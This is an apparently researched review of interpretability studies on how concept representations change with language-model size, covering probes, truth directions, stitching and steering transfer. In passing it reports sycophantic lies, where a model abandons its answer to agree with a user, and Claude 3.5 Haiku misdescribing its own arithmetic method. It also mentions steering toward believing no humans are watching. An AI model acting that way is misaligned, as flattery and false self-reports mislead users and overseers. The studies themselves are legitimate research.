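Probe accuracy doesn't always keep improving with size. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether probes could predict from a model's activations, before it answers, if it will recall a fact. In Pythia, AUROC was 0.55 at 70 million parameters, 0.84 at 1.4 billion, 0.86 at 6.9 billion and 0.85 at 12 billion.

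The labels differ between these models because each fact counts as known or forgotten according to the model's own predictions. Tamoyan and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy gain over a baseline grows steadily with model size, from 0 to 12 percentage points. The gain grows because the baseline falls from 82% to 67% as the mix of labels changes, while the probe's own accuracy falls only from 82% to 79%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that mix in the same way, jumps and then plateaus.

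Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar pattern on a different task. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. A random guess among the listed tasks would be right one time in six. At the end of training, probes on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters were close to that level, while those on models with 1 to 6.9 billion reached 65% to 71%.

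That looks more like a missing ability than a weak one. But a probe on a small model can also score near chance because it had too few labels, even if the model does represent the distinction. Under Wu and Wei's truth law, a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model would have an error of 0.47 after 500 labels, but its error would eventually fall to 0.17 with more labels.

A model can also fail to use information that a probe can read. In one set of 400 trials, the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia answered 272 wrongly, and the probe identified the right task in 225 of those.

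The source of the labels also matters. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for the difficulty of mathematics and coding problems and measured the gap between the probe's ranking of problems and a perfect one. When the difficulty ratings came from people's results, doubling a model's size shrank the gap by only about 3% for mathematics problems and 4% for coding problems. The gap shrank by about 1% when the ratings came from other language models' results, and size explained little of the variation. A weak trend with size may therefore reflect poor labels rather than the models themselves.

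Reading a concept more clearly and dividing it more finely are harder to separate when the concept is a continuous quantity such as place or time, because a more accurate probe can tell more cases apart. According to Wu and Wei, Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that linear probes for place and time worked better in larger Llama-2 models, across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe that is typically off by 500 kilometres can't reliably tell Paris from Brussels, which are about 260 kilometres apart, but one that is off by 50 can. A probe for a yes-or-no label such as truth or harm still sorts cases into only two groups, however accurate it is.

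In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company Guide Labs also reports a benefit from size in its own models, which learn to detect a fixed library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts during training. Larger models detected the concepts more accurately, while more training text brought each concept's effect on the output closer to its human label. But Guide Labs trained these models specifically to use the library, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models. The library is also the same at every size, so again the labelled concepts could not become finer in larger models.

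### When the label depends on a clause

Of Wu and Wei's six tasks, policy violation comes closest to testing how finely a model distinguishes kinds of harm. Each pair shows the same content twice, with different clauses from one list of harms. In one example, a user asks how to hack into an ex-partner's account and the chatbot suggests a tracking app. This violates the clause on cybercrime but not the one on physical harm. A probe that detected only that the content was harmful would give both versions the same score.

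Size helped less here than on any other task. Doubling the model cut the error by about 11% in Qwen2.5 and about 3% in Gemma-4, where the exponent was only 0.04. The size law also fitted less closely. For the Qwen2.5 models it was off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other tasks.

This pattern could mean that models gain little in granularity as they grow, but noisy labels could also produce it. Some labels come from human votes, some from the categories listed in a source dataset, and some from language models acting as judges. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, even a probe that matched content to clauses perfectly would have an error of 0.05. There is some evidence that noise is not the full explanation. When Wu and Wei fitted an alternative law with a constant minimum error, they estimated that minimum at only 0.002 for this task in Qwen2.5, with an interval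 reaching up to 0.023.

A bigger problem is that the prompt contains the clause. The model has to compare two pieces of text, so the task partly tests reading comprehension, and a model could pass without dividing harms that way on its own. The clauses also vary in how similar they are. Cybercrime and physical harm are easy to tell apart, while "economic crime" and "white-collar crime", which appear in the same list, overlap heavily. The published results pool all these pairs. Splitting the error by how similar the two clauses are would be easy and would show whether larger models improve most on similar pairs, as one would expect if their concepts of harm were finer.

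### Probing a category and its parts

A direct test would train probes for a parent category and for its subcategories on the same examples, across several sizes of one model family. Dishonesty is a convenient parent, since lying and misleading are both kinds of it. Suppose someone is selling a car that has been in an accident. An honest seller mentions the accident, a lying seller denies it, and a misleading seller says truthfully that the car has never broken down. The experiment would go like this:

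1. Write many such triples, varying the wording so that no word or phrase gives the answer away.
2. Train a parent probe to separate honest sellers from the other two.
3. Train a child probe to separate lying from misleading, using only the dishonest examples.
4. Add labels until both errors level off, then compare the floors across model sizes.

The child probe must exclude the honest examples. Otherwise it could score well by recognising dishonesty in general. These invented errors show what different outcomes would look like:

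| As models grow | Parent error, small to large | Child error, small to large |
|---|---|---|
| Both distinctions become clearer | 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.08 |
| The concept splits | 0.06 to 0.05 | 0.49 to 0.08 |
| The subcategories merge | 0.06 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.30 |

A child distinction will usually be harder to read than its parent at every model size, so a gap between their errors is weak evidence that a small model lacks the child distinction. Stronger evidence would be a small model with low parent error whose child error stays near 0.5 however many labels the probe gets. Even then, it would be worth trying a nonlinear probe before concluding that the distinction was absent. Nava and Wyart's theory, in which extra dimensions add finer branches to a tree of meanings, predicts something like the second row.

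The closest existing study is the one of Reddit comments by Iyer and colleagues, who trained probes at all three levels of detail in their emotion labels and scored them by F1 averaged over categories. The differences between the smallest and largest model in each family are small:

| Models, in billions of parameters | 28 emotions | 7 families | 4 sentiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 to 8 | +0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
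| Gemma, 2 to 9 | −0.008 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Qwen, 3 to 7 | +0.036 | +0.033 | +0.031 |

Only Qwen improved noticeably, and it improved by almost the same amount at every level of detail. That fits the first row of the invented table better than the second. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and the 28-way probe is not a child probe in the sense above, because it can improve by separating joy from anger as well as fear from nervousness. Fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs of emotions that most often shared a cluster in every model, so a probe that only separates those two would be a good place to start.

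A study of grammar covers a wider range of model sizes. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using tests that cover 67 specific contrasts. The probes clearly separated the two in a wide range of models, and the separation carried over across many kinds of grammatical error, which suggests a general concept of "ungrammatical". Because the tests don't distinguish which rule a sentence breaks, the results can't show whether larger models divide that concept more finely.

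Probes for a parent category and its children could also both succeed even if the model doesn't use the hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that parent categories were linearly readable in all four models it tested. Editing activations along the directions it found changed the predicted words fairly reliably in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but only weakly in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion.

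The best evidence that larger models divide concepts more finely comes from outputs rather than probes. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is". It then used each model's next-word probabilities to build a tree of broader and narrower emotions. Larger models produced trees with more emotions and more levels. The study covers a much larger range of sizes than the emotion probes did, and the trees look like broad concepts splitting into narrower ones. But a model can have a distinction in its activations and rarely use the word for it, so the smaller models may have lacked the vocabulary rather than the concepts. Parent and child probes on the same three models would help distinguish these explanations.

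## Larger models that merge distinctions smaller models keep

The larger Llama models divided emotions into more kinds, but larger models can also group together things that smaller models separate. A small model may represent a French sentence and its English translation quite differently, while a larger one represents what they have in common. In most of the cases below, the larger model can still make the smaller model's distinction, so few are mergers in the strict sense.

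### Features shared between languages

In 2025, Anthropic measured how many features Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses in more than one language. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. To calculate the overlap between two versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If the English and French versions each activate 100 features and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%. If they share 40, it is 40/160, or 25%. As a baseline, the researchers compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

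Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference is especially large for two pairs of languages that don't share an alphabet, English and Chinese, and French and Chinese. Most of the sharing occurs in the middle layers. The first and last layers, which deal with the words themselves, are specific to each language.

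Haiku also keeps some features that distinguish the languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses the same core features for smallness and for opposites, then answers in the language of the question. It answered in a different language when the researchers swapped only the features that track language.

Anthropic does not state the smaller model's size, so we can't use the ratio to work out how fast sharing grows with model size. The overlap also depends on the dictionary of features. A dictionary that splits "smallness" into separate English and French features would give a lower overlap, even with the same model.

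Training matters as well as size. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by their activations and checked whether English sentences and their Mandarin translations fell into the same groups. They shared groups most in Qwen, less in Llama and not at all in GPT-2, the English-only contrast. The Qwen and Llama models both had about 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them.

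### A general direction for truth

The best-known case of a concept becoming more general with model size is in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, then plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most.

Representations of statements about numbers changed most clearly with model size. In the smallest model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The 70-billion-parameter model separated true from false along a common direction for both kinds.

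Four statements show what the middle pattern amounts to:

| Statement | Is the first number larger? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Eighty is larger than fifty | Yes | Yes |
| Eighty is smaller than fifty | Yes | No |
| Fifty is larger than eighty | No | No |
| Fifty is smaller than eighty | No | Yes |

If true "larger than" statements are grouped with false "smaller than" statements, the model's most prominent distinction matches the middle column, while the largest model's matches the last column. Both distinctions divide the same four statements into two groups, so this is reorganization rather than merging. The 70-billion-parameter model presumably still computes which number is larger, since judging the statement requires it.

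These plots show only the most prominent directions, and a smaller model may have a less prominent one for truth. In fact, when Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of number statement, the probes classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model as well as the 70-billion one.

They also tested whether the models use such directions. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in one dataset, then added it to the activations while the model judged a false statement about a Spanish word, or subtracted it for a true one. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse.

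| Source of the direction | 13 billion: false to true / true to false | 70 billion: false to true / true to false |
|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" statements | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text with no factual claim | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

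The direction from both kinds of number statement works much better in the larger model, as one would expect if that model represents truth more generally. But the direction from cities works equally well in both models. In the last row, a direction unrelated to facts also changed many verdicts, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a similar trend with negation. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. Llama-3.1-8B matched the older, larger Llama-2-13B, which again suggests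 that better training can substitute for size.

Part of the trend may come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost every negated statement, and in the middle layers they began to classify them correctly. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, and for Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the activations still in transition. A probe at a deeper layer might well have generalized to more topics. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in the 13-billion-parameter model they studied, where the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then shared. A concept that looks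 less general in a small model may therefore be the same concept at an earlier stage of processing.

### Where the truth direction fails

An 8-billion-parameter model's truth direction covers only some kinds of statement, even in the model's best layers. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained the answer, but along a different direction. The direction for simple facts also changed with the prompt, becoming nearly perpendicular to the original when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it.

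In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal that its own answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset of factual questions also worked on others, but they mostly failed to transfer between factual questions and mathematics or biology. Probes for different tasks usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

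Neither challenge involved a model with more than about 9 billion parameters, so a general truth direction might appear only in larger models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the others. But they were little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user.

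A probe trained on all the domains together worked on each of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues then removed that probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found all worked across domains. After removing four of these directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. Each probe still did well on its own domain but fell towards chance on the others. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore has both general and domain-specific directions for truth, so finding one kind doesn't show that the other is missing.

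The specific directions also seem to matter more for behaviour. Steering along them made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

Model size had little effect on the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. In Llama base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After chat training, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. I find this more informative about concepts like honesty than the results on cities and numbers, because people would want the general concept to apply to sycophancy.

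### Grouping by word and grouping by context

A model can merge cases under one description and split them under another. *Representations as Language* (Conklin and Smith, 2024) reports this in very small models, with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, trained to turn questions about films into database queries.

They divided the range of each dimension into equal bins and counted how often the activations fell into each. If pₙ is the share in bin n, the entropy of the dimension is

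H = −Σ pₙ log pₙ,

which is highest when the activations spread evenly over the bins and zero when they all fall into one. Lower average entropy means a more compressed representation. To measure how well a model separates a label, such as a particular word, they compared the distribution over bins for that label with the distribution for all the others. The score is 0 if the two are identical and close to 1 if they don't overlap.

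Larger models compressed their activations more than smaller models did, and they performed better on the task. They were worse at separating individual tokens and parts of speech but better at separating pairs of adjacent tokens.

A larger model can merge some distinctions while adding others. Suppose a small model groups "river bank" with "savings bank" because they share a word. A larger model might instead group "river bank" with "lake shore", and "savings bank" with "credit union". The larger model looks coarser when measured by word, because "bank" now shares groups with "shore" and "union". It looks finer when measured by context, because it separates two uses of "bank". Each new group has 50% precision and 50% recall against the old "bank" group, which is consistent with a reorganization.

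Compression doesn't necessarily mean fewer distinctions. Two dimensions with eight levels each use 3 bits per dimension and can distinguish 64 cases, while eight dimensions with two levels each use only 1 bit per dimension and can distinguish 256. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which has a tiny alphabet but uses longer signals, and so survives noise better. On their account, a larger model can make coarser distinctions in each dimension because it has more dimensions.

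Whether this carries over to large language models is an open question. The models tested learned a single narrow task, and the largest had 256 dimensions, a third of the width of GPT-2 Small.

### Convergence between models

If larger models arrive at more general concepts, they might all arrive at the same ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

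Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the evidence for the hypothesis is an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. There are 144 such comparisons between two 12-layer models and 2,304 between two 48-layer models.

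To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between language ability and one common score, which compares whole representations, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that counts only how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

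*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that convergence isn't limited to close neighbours. The paper links all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total distance, and finds that more capable models increasingly share these links too. When the distances also had to match closely, the trend flattened. Models could therefore share links but still differ widely in granularity. For example, fraud could be the nearest neighbour of theft in two models, even though one places them almost together and the other places them far apart.

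Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 67 language models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave each model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word described. They then measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of concepts, and correlated these similarities between models. Models that named more than 70% of the concepts correctly resembled one another, while those below 50% differed in various ways. A model's similarity to Llama3-70B correlated with its accuracy on the naming task (0.87) and on other language and reasoning tasks (0.83).

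Some of this is expected, because a model that fails to work out that a description means the moon will place the description somewhere else, so the measure partly repeats the accuracy score. The link with other tasks is harder to explain this way. Larger models generally did better, but Xu and colleagues note exceptions, which they attribute to limits in model size or the quality of training data.

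Specht and colleagues found much less agreement between families. For every pair of tokens, they measured how strongly each model grouped the two together, then averaged the differences between models. Qwen models of different sizes matched closely, but models from different families matched only weakly. The two studies may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues compared object concepts after a task that demands a definition, whereas the groups Specht and colleagues found in ordinary text were often grammatical. Many tokens also belonged to no group, with a median of only 45% covered.

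Specht and colleagues report a more fine-grained pattern in the middle of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 8-billion one. But this pattern shows which layers resemble one another, not how many concepts each contains. The close match within the Qwen family is more relevant, because it suggests that larger models mostly keep the groupings of smaller models in the same family. The success of linear maps between small and large models is also consistent with this.

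### Clearer concepts, then alien ones

Chris Olah and Evan Hubinger, two AI safety researchers, conjecture that as models become more capable, their abstractions first become clearer to people, because the models settle on the same useful concepts that people have. Beyond some point, they suggest, models find better concepts than ours, and their abstractions become alien.

There is decent evidence that larger models have features that apply across languages, truth directions that apply across more kinds of statement, and more selective shared neurons. Xu and colleagues found that Llama3-70B's word similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. But Shani and Soffer's comparison of human and model categories showed that size alone doesn't determine how closely a model matches people.

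Evidence for the second half is thin. The closest example is perhaps how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic found one pathway that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the school method of carrying the one. The method it used is unfamiliar and its explanation was wrong, but researchers could still describe each step in ordinary words, so the concepts involved are familiar.

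Most current methods would also miss an alien concept, because the tests of truth, emotion and object concepts all start from human categories. A sparse autoencoder could detect one, but only as a latent with no obvious meaning, and a badly fitted latent looks the same. Checking whether the same unexplained latent appears in several separately trained large models and affects their predictions could help researchers distinguish the two.

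The conjecture also implies that the match with human similarity ratings should improve as models become more capable, then worsen. A good result for a 70-billion-parameter model fits this prediction, but it fits continued improvement equally well.

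## Moving features from a small model into a larger one

If a larger model keeps a small model's groupings and adds to them, a direction for "French text" found in the small model should still work when translated into the larger model's activations. Researchers test this with a stitch, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) fitted to estimate one model's activations from another's on the same text. The SAE stitching described earlier needed no such map because it moved latents between dictionaries for a single model.

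### Fitting the maps

Chen and colleagues fitted stitches for three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. For each pair, they trained two maps together, one from the small model to the larger one and one in the opposite direction. The first maps the small model's activations h to hP + b, where the matrix P and the constant b are learned.

Training minimises four squared errors. Two measure how far each map's output is from the other model's actual activations. The other two measure how far each model's activations end up from their starting values after being mapped to the other model and back. Training uses only ordinary web text, without concept labels.

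To test a stitch, the researchers ran one model up to a middle or later layer, applied the map, and let the other model's remaining layers predict the next token. These are the resulting losses, where lower is better:

| | Pythia, 70M and 160M | GPT-2, Small and Medium | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Start in small, finish in larger | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
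| Start in larger, finish in small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small model, mapped up and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger model, mapped down and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

A loss of 2.36 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2.36), or about 9.4%. The hybrid that starts in the 2B model and finishes in the 9B gives it 3.8%, which is worse than the 2B model alone at 8.0%. The hybrid clearly works, but the 9B's later layers predict the next token less well from the translated activations than the 2B's own later layers do from the originals.

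Mapping activations into the other model's space and back reveals more about granularity. The 2B's activations come back from the 9B's space almost intact. The 9B's activations lose more in the 2B's space, and the typical probability drops from 9.4% to 7.0%. The lost information helps prediction, but it could be either finer concepts or more precise versions of the same concepts.

### Transferred autoencoders and probes

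A stitch can transfer a whole SAE from a small model to a larger one. To use the 2B model's SAE on the 9B model, one maps the 9B model's activations down, runs the SAE and maps the result back up. Both maps are affine, so they can be folded into the SAE's weights to produce an SAE that runs directly on the larger model. The transferred SAE is fairly poor, leaving 42% of the variance unexplained in the 9B model, compared with 21% for the original SAE in the 2B model. The unexplained variance rises from 11% to 39% for the GPT-2 pair and from 17% to 52% for the Pythia pair.

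The transferred weights are still a good starting point for training an SAE on the larger model. On the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, an SAE that started from them needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random weights. The stitch took about 1% as much computation as training an SAE. The saving depends on already having a trained SAE for the small model, and it disappears for small dictionaries.

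Latents that started from the stitch also moved less during training than latents that started at random, which suggests that the stitch puts many features close to their correct positions. But the starting point influences where training ends, which weakens this evidence of shared features.

Probes transferred better than SAEs. Across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model's down-mapped activations as the larger model's own probe was. Probes limited to a few SAE latents also beat chance on most tasks, but they did badly on the programming-language and human-language tasks until the researchers retrained them on the same latents.

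The larger model evidently keeps these distinctions, but it may also have split them into finer ones. Suppose the small model has one direction for animals, while the larger one has perpendicular directions for dogs and cats. The down map can send both the dog direction and the cat direction to "animals". The transferred probe then detects dogs and cats with perfect precision and recall, even though the larger model has split the concept.

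Steering works less well in this example. The up map has to send "animals" to a single vector, and the average, 0.75 × dog + 0.25 × cat, minimises squared error. Adding that vector to the larger model would mostly make it write about dogs.

Steering vectors therefore transfer through the map from the source model to the target, while probes transfer through the transpose of the reverse map. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three of the 12 were conclusive under criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. Because the models are close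 in size, feature splitting with scale is unlikely to explain this difference. Even so, successful transfer of a probe does not guarantee that steering will transfer.

### Steering in twenty languages

Chen and colleagues tested steering by making the Gemma models answer in another language. For each of 20 European languages, they built a steering vector from parallel texts in English and that language, then applied it while the model answered 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The table gives the share of answers in the target language for seven of the 20:

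| Language | 2B, own vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from the 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 2% | 1% |

Across all 20 languages, the transferred vectors worked in 22% of answers and the 9B's own vectors in 32%. Neither average is typical of the individual languages. Six transferred vectors (German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch) worked in more than half of answers, while twelve worked in 4% or less.

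The 2B model did have usable directions for those twelve languages, since its vectors produced the right language in 19% to 85% of its own answers. The failure therefore came from mapping the vectors into the larger model. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in the web text used to fit the stitch, which makes sense, because a map fitted almost entirely to English is unlikely to handle Greek well. A map could mishandle any concept with few examples in the fitting text, even if both models have that concept.

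The 9B model's own steering vector for French barely works, but the 2B model's French vector works well in the 9B. The 9B can write French, so a weak steering vector doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. Nor does the performance of the 9B's own vector set an upper limit on how well a transferred vector can work.

### Structural and semantic features

The finding most relevant to granularity is about which features transfer. Chen and colleagues sorted the latents of the small model's SAE into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each test sentence five times, replacing the content words but keeping the grammar and punctuation. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a latent as structural if it fired on all six versions (e.g. one for the last comma in a list) and as semantic if it fired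 on only some of them (e.g. one for food).

They then measured whether each latent has the same function in both models. At every token, they multiplied the latent's activation strength by how much its direction promotes the actual next token. They did this for the original latent in the small model and the transferred latent in the larger one, then correlated the two series. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while most semantic features transferred either well or hardly at all.

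Chen and colleagues suggest that the new dimensions in larger models may mostly hold "increasingly specific semantic directions", while the space for basic grammar stays similar. If so, larger models would share a core with smaller ones and differ by splitting semantic features or adding new ones.

The experiment supports this reading only indirectly, because all of the latents come from the small model. When a semantic latent fails to transfer, the stitch can't place a feature of the small model in the larger one, which doesn't show that the larger model has added features of its own. A direct test would transfer the larger model's latents to the small one and check whether those that fail are the more specific ones.

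Frequency may also explain the result, as the researchers note. Structural features fire more often, so they account for more of the variance, and a map that minimises squared error will favour them. The languages showed the same dependence on frequency. The Pythia and Gemma pairs gave somewhat similar patterns to GPT-2, but this explanation would apply to them too. The measure is also purely correlational, and the sorting is noisy. For instance, a latent that fires only on the word "But" counts as structural because the rewrites keep that word.

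### Dimensions that no transferred direction can reach

Some loss is unavoidable when a linear map moves features from a small model into a larger one. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions and those of the 9B have 3,584. The map's outputs therefore span at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger space, leaving at least 1,280 (36%) that features from the small model can't reach.

For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y, x + y) goes from two dimensions to three, but its outputs fill only a tilted plane. No change in the input can move the output by (0, 0, 1), because that direction points out of the plane. Adding a constant shifts the plane, but it stays two-dimensional. Similarly, a transferred SAE can read and write only within the part of the larger model's space that the map can reach. Chen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for its poor reconstructions.

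We can't infer how many concepts the 9B has that the 2B lacks from its 1,280 extra dimensions. With superposition, those dimensions could hold many thousands of new features or none. If the larger model only spreads the same features over more dimensions, interference between them falls by 36% (from 1/2,304 to 1/3,584).

Most concepts would lie at least partly in the reachable part. A random direction in the larger space has, on average, 2,304/3,584, or 64%, of its squared length there. The closest reachable direction therefore has a cosine similarity to it of about √0.64 = 0.8, which might be enough for steering.

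The count of unreachable dimensions can also be too low. It is zero for two models of equal width, but the deeper model could still draw distinctions that the other doesn't. The rank argument establishes little more than a limit on what a linear transfer can carry.

### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, make a more optimistic case. They propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer all draw on one universal set of features, and that an affine map therefore links their activations. Write u for the sum of universal features active on some text. Each model keeps a compressed version of it:

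h_small = P_small u + b_small

h_large = P_large u + b_large

Moving a feature from the small model into the larger one means undoing the small model's compression as well as possible, then applying the larger model's. Both steps are linear, so the combined map is affine.

Compression loses information, so the route is exact only if the small model keeps everything about u that the larger model uses. The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength, which rules out splitting. The hypothesis is therefore not a reason to expect equal granularity, which needs separate evidence.

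One piece of that evidence seems uninformative. Bello and colleagues took SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used a linear map to predict the 2B's latent directions from the 9B's. The error was about 114, which they call low. But the two SAEs list their latents in unrelated orders, so the test pairs each latent with an arbitrary one from the other model. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the matrix of 2B directions has norm √16,384 = 128, and fitting it with 3,584 meaningless predictors would leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113. The random matrices in their comparison had much larger errors, perhaps because their rows were much longer.

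The steering results are better evidence. The experiment used 13 sets of two-option questions on topics such as openness, narcissism and whether the model subscribes to deontology. Each question measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer to the other, first with its own steering vector and then with one mapped from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 for short-sighted reward seeking to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

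Those numbers are high partly because the 9B tends to give the same answer to some questions whatever is added to its activations. With no steering at all, the two sets of answers would be identical. Comparing the *change* that each vector causes, with a random vector as a control, would show how much of the agreement comes from the transfer.

Bello and colleagues leave open how large the size difference between models can be before transfer stops working. They give 100 million to 70 billion parameters as an example of a gap that might be too wide.

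### Transplanting emotions between Pythia models

*ConTrans* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes concept transplantation, a method that maps a source model's steering vector into a target model and adds it there. The researchers used five Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and moved emotion vectors from each model into each of the five. They gave the target model a scenario about one emotion, added the vector for another, and checked whether the model now named the added emotion.

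Transfers mostly worked among the three larger models. The two smallest, with 14 and 70 million parameters, neither improved other models' scores nor gained from other models' vectors. Distinct clusters for the emotions appeared in plots of the activations only for models with at least 410 million parameters. Dong and colleagues suggest that transplantation pushes the target model along a direction it already has rather than installing a new concept.

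This is some of the better evidence that a very small model can lack a usable concept. The threshold is also close to the one Sawmya and colleagues found for academic subjects. I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, since a 70-million-parameter model may fail to name an emotion for other reasons, and a faint distinction may not be visible in a two-dimensional plot.

Dong and colleagues also used this method to transfer a vector for honesty from the chat version of Llama-2 7B to the 13B base model. They extracted the vector by asking the chat model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. Adding it raised the 13B base model's accuracy on a test of misleading questions from 17.9% to 36.5%, about the same as with a vector from the 13B's own chat version (35.9%). A vector from the 7B base model raised accuracy to only 25.1%, so the source model's training matters as well as its size. Even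 with the 7B chat model's vector, the 13B model still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a much wider gap in size did not prevent the transfer. These models reason in writing before they answer, and they often stop to check their work in a paragraph that starts with "Wait". Vitenko built a direction that discourages these checks in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. He trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. He then took 35 points in one solved problem where the model was about to check itself, and edited each description to predict an ordinary next step instead. The direction was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions.

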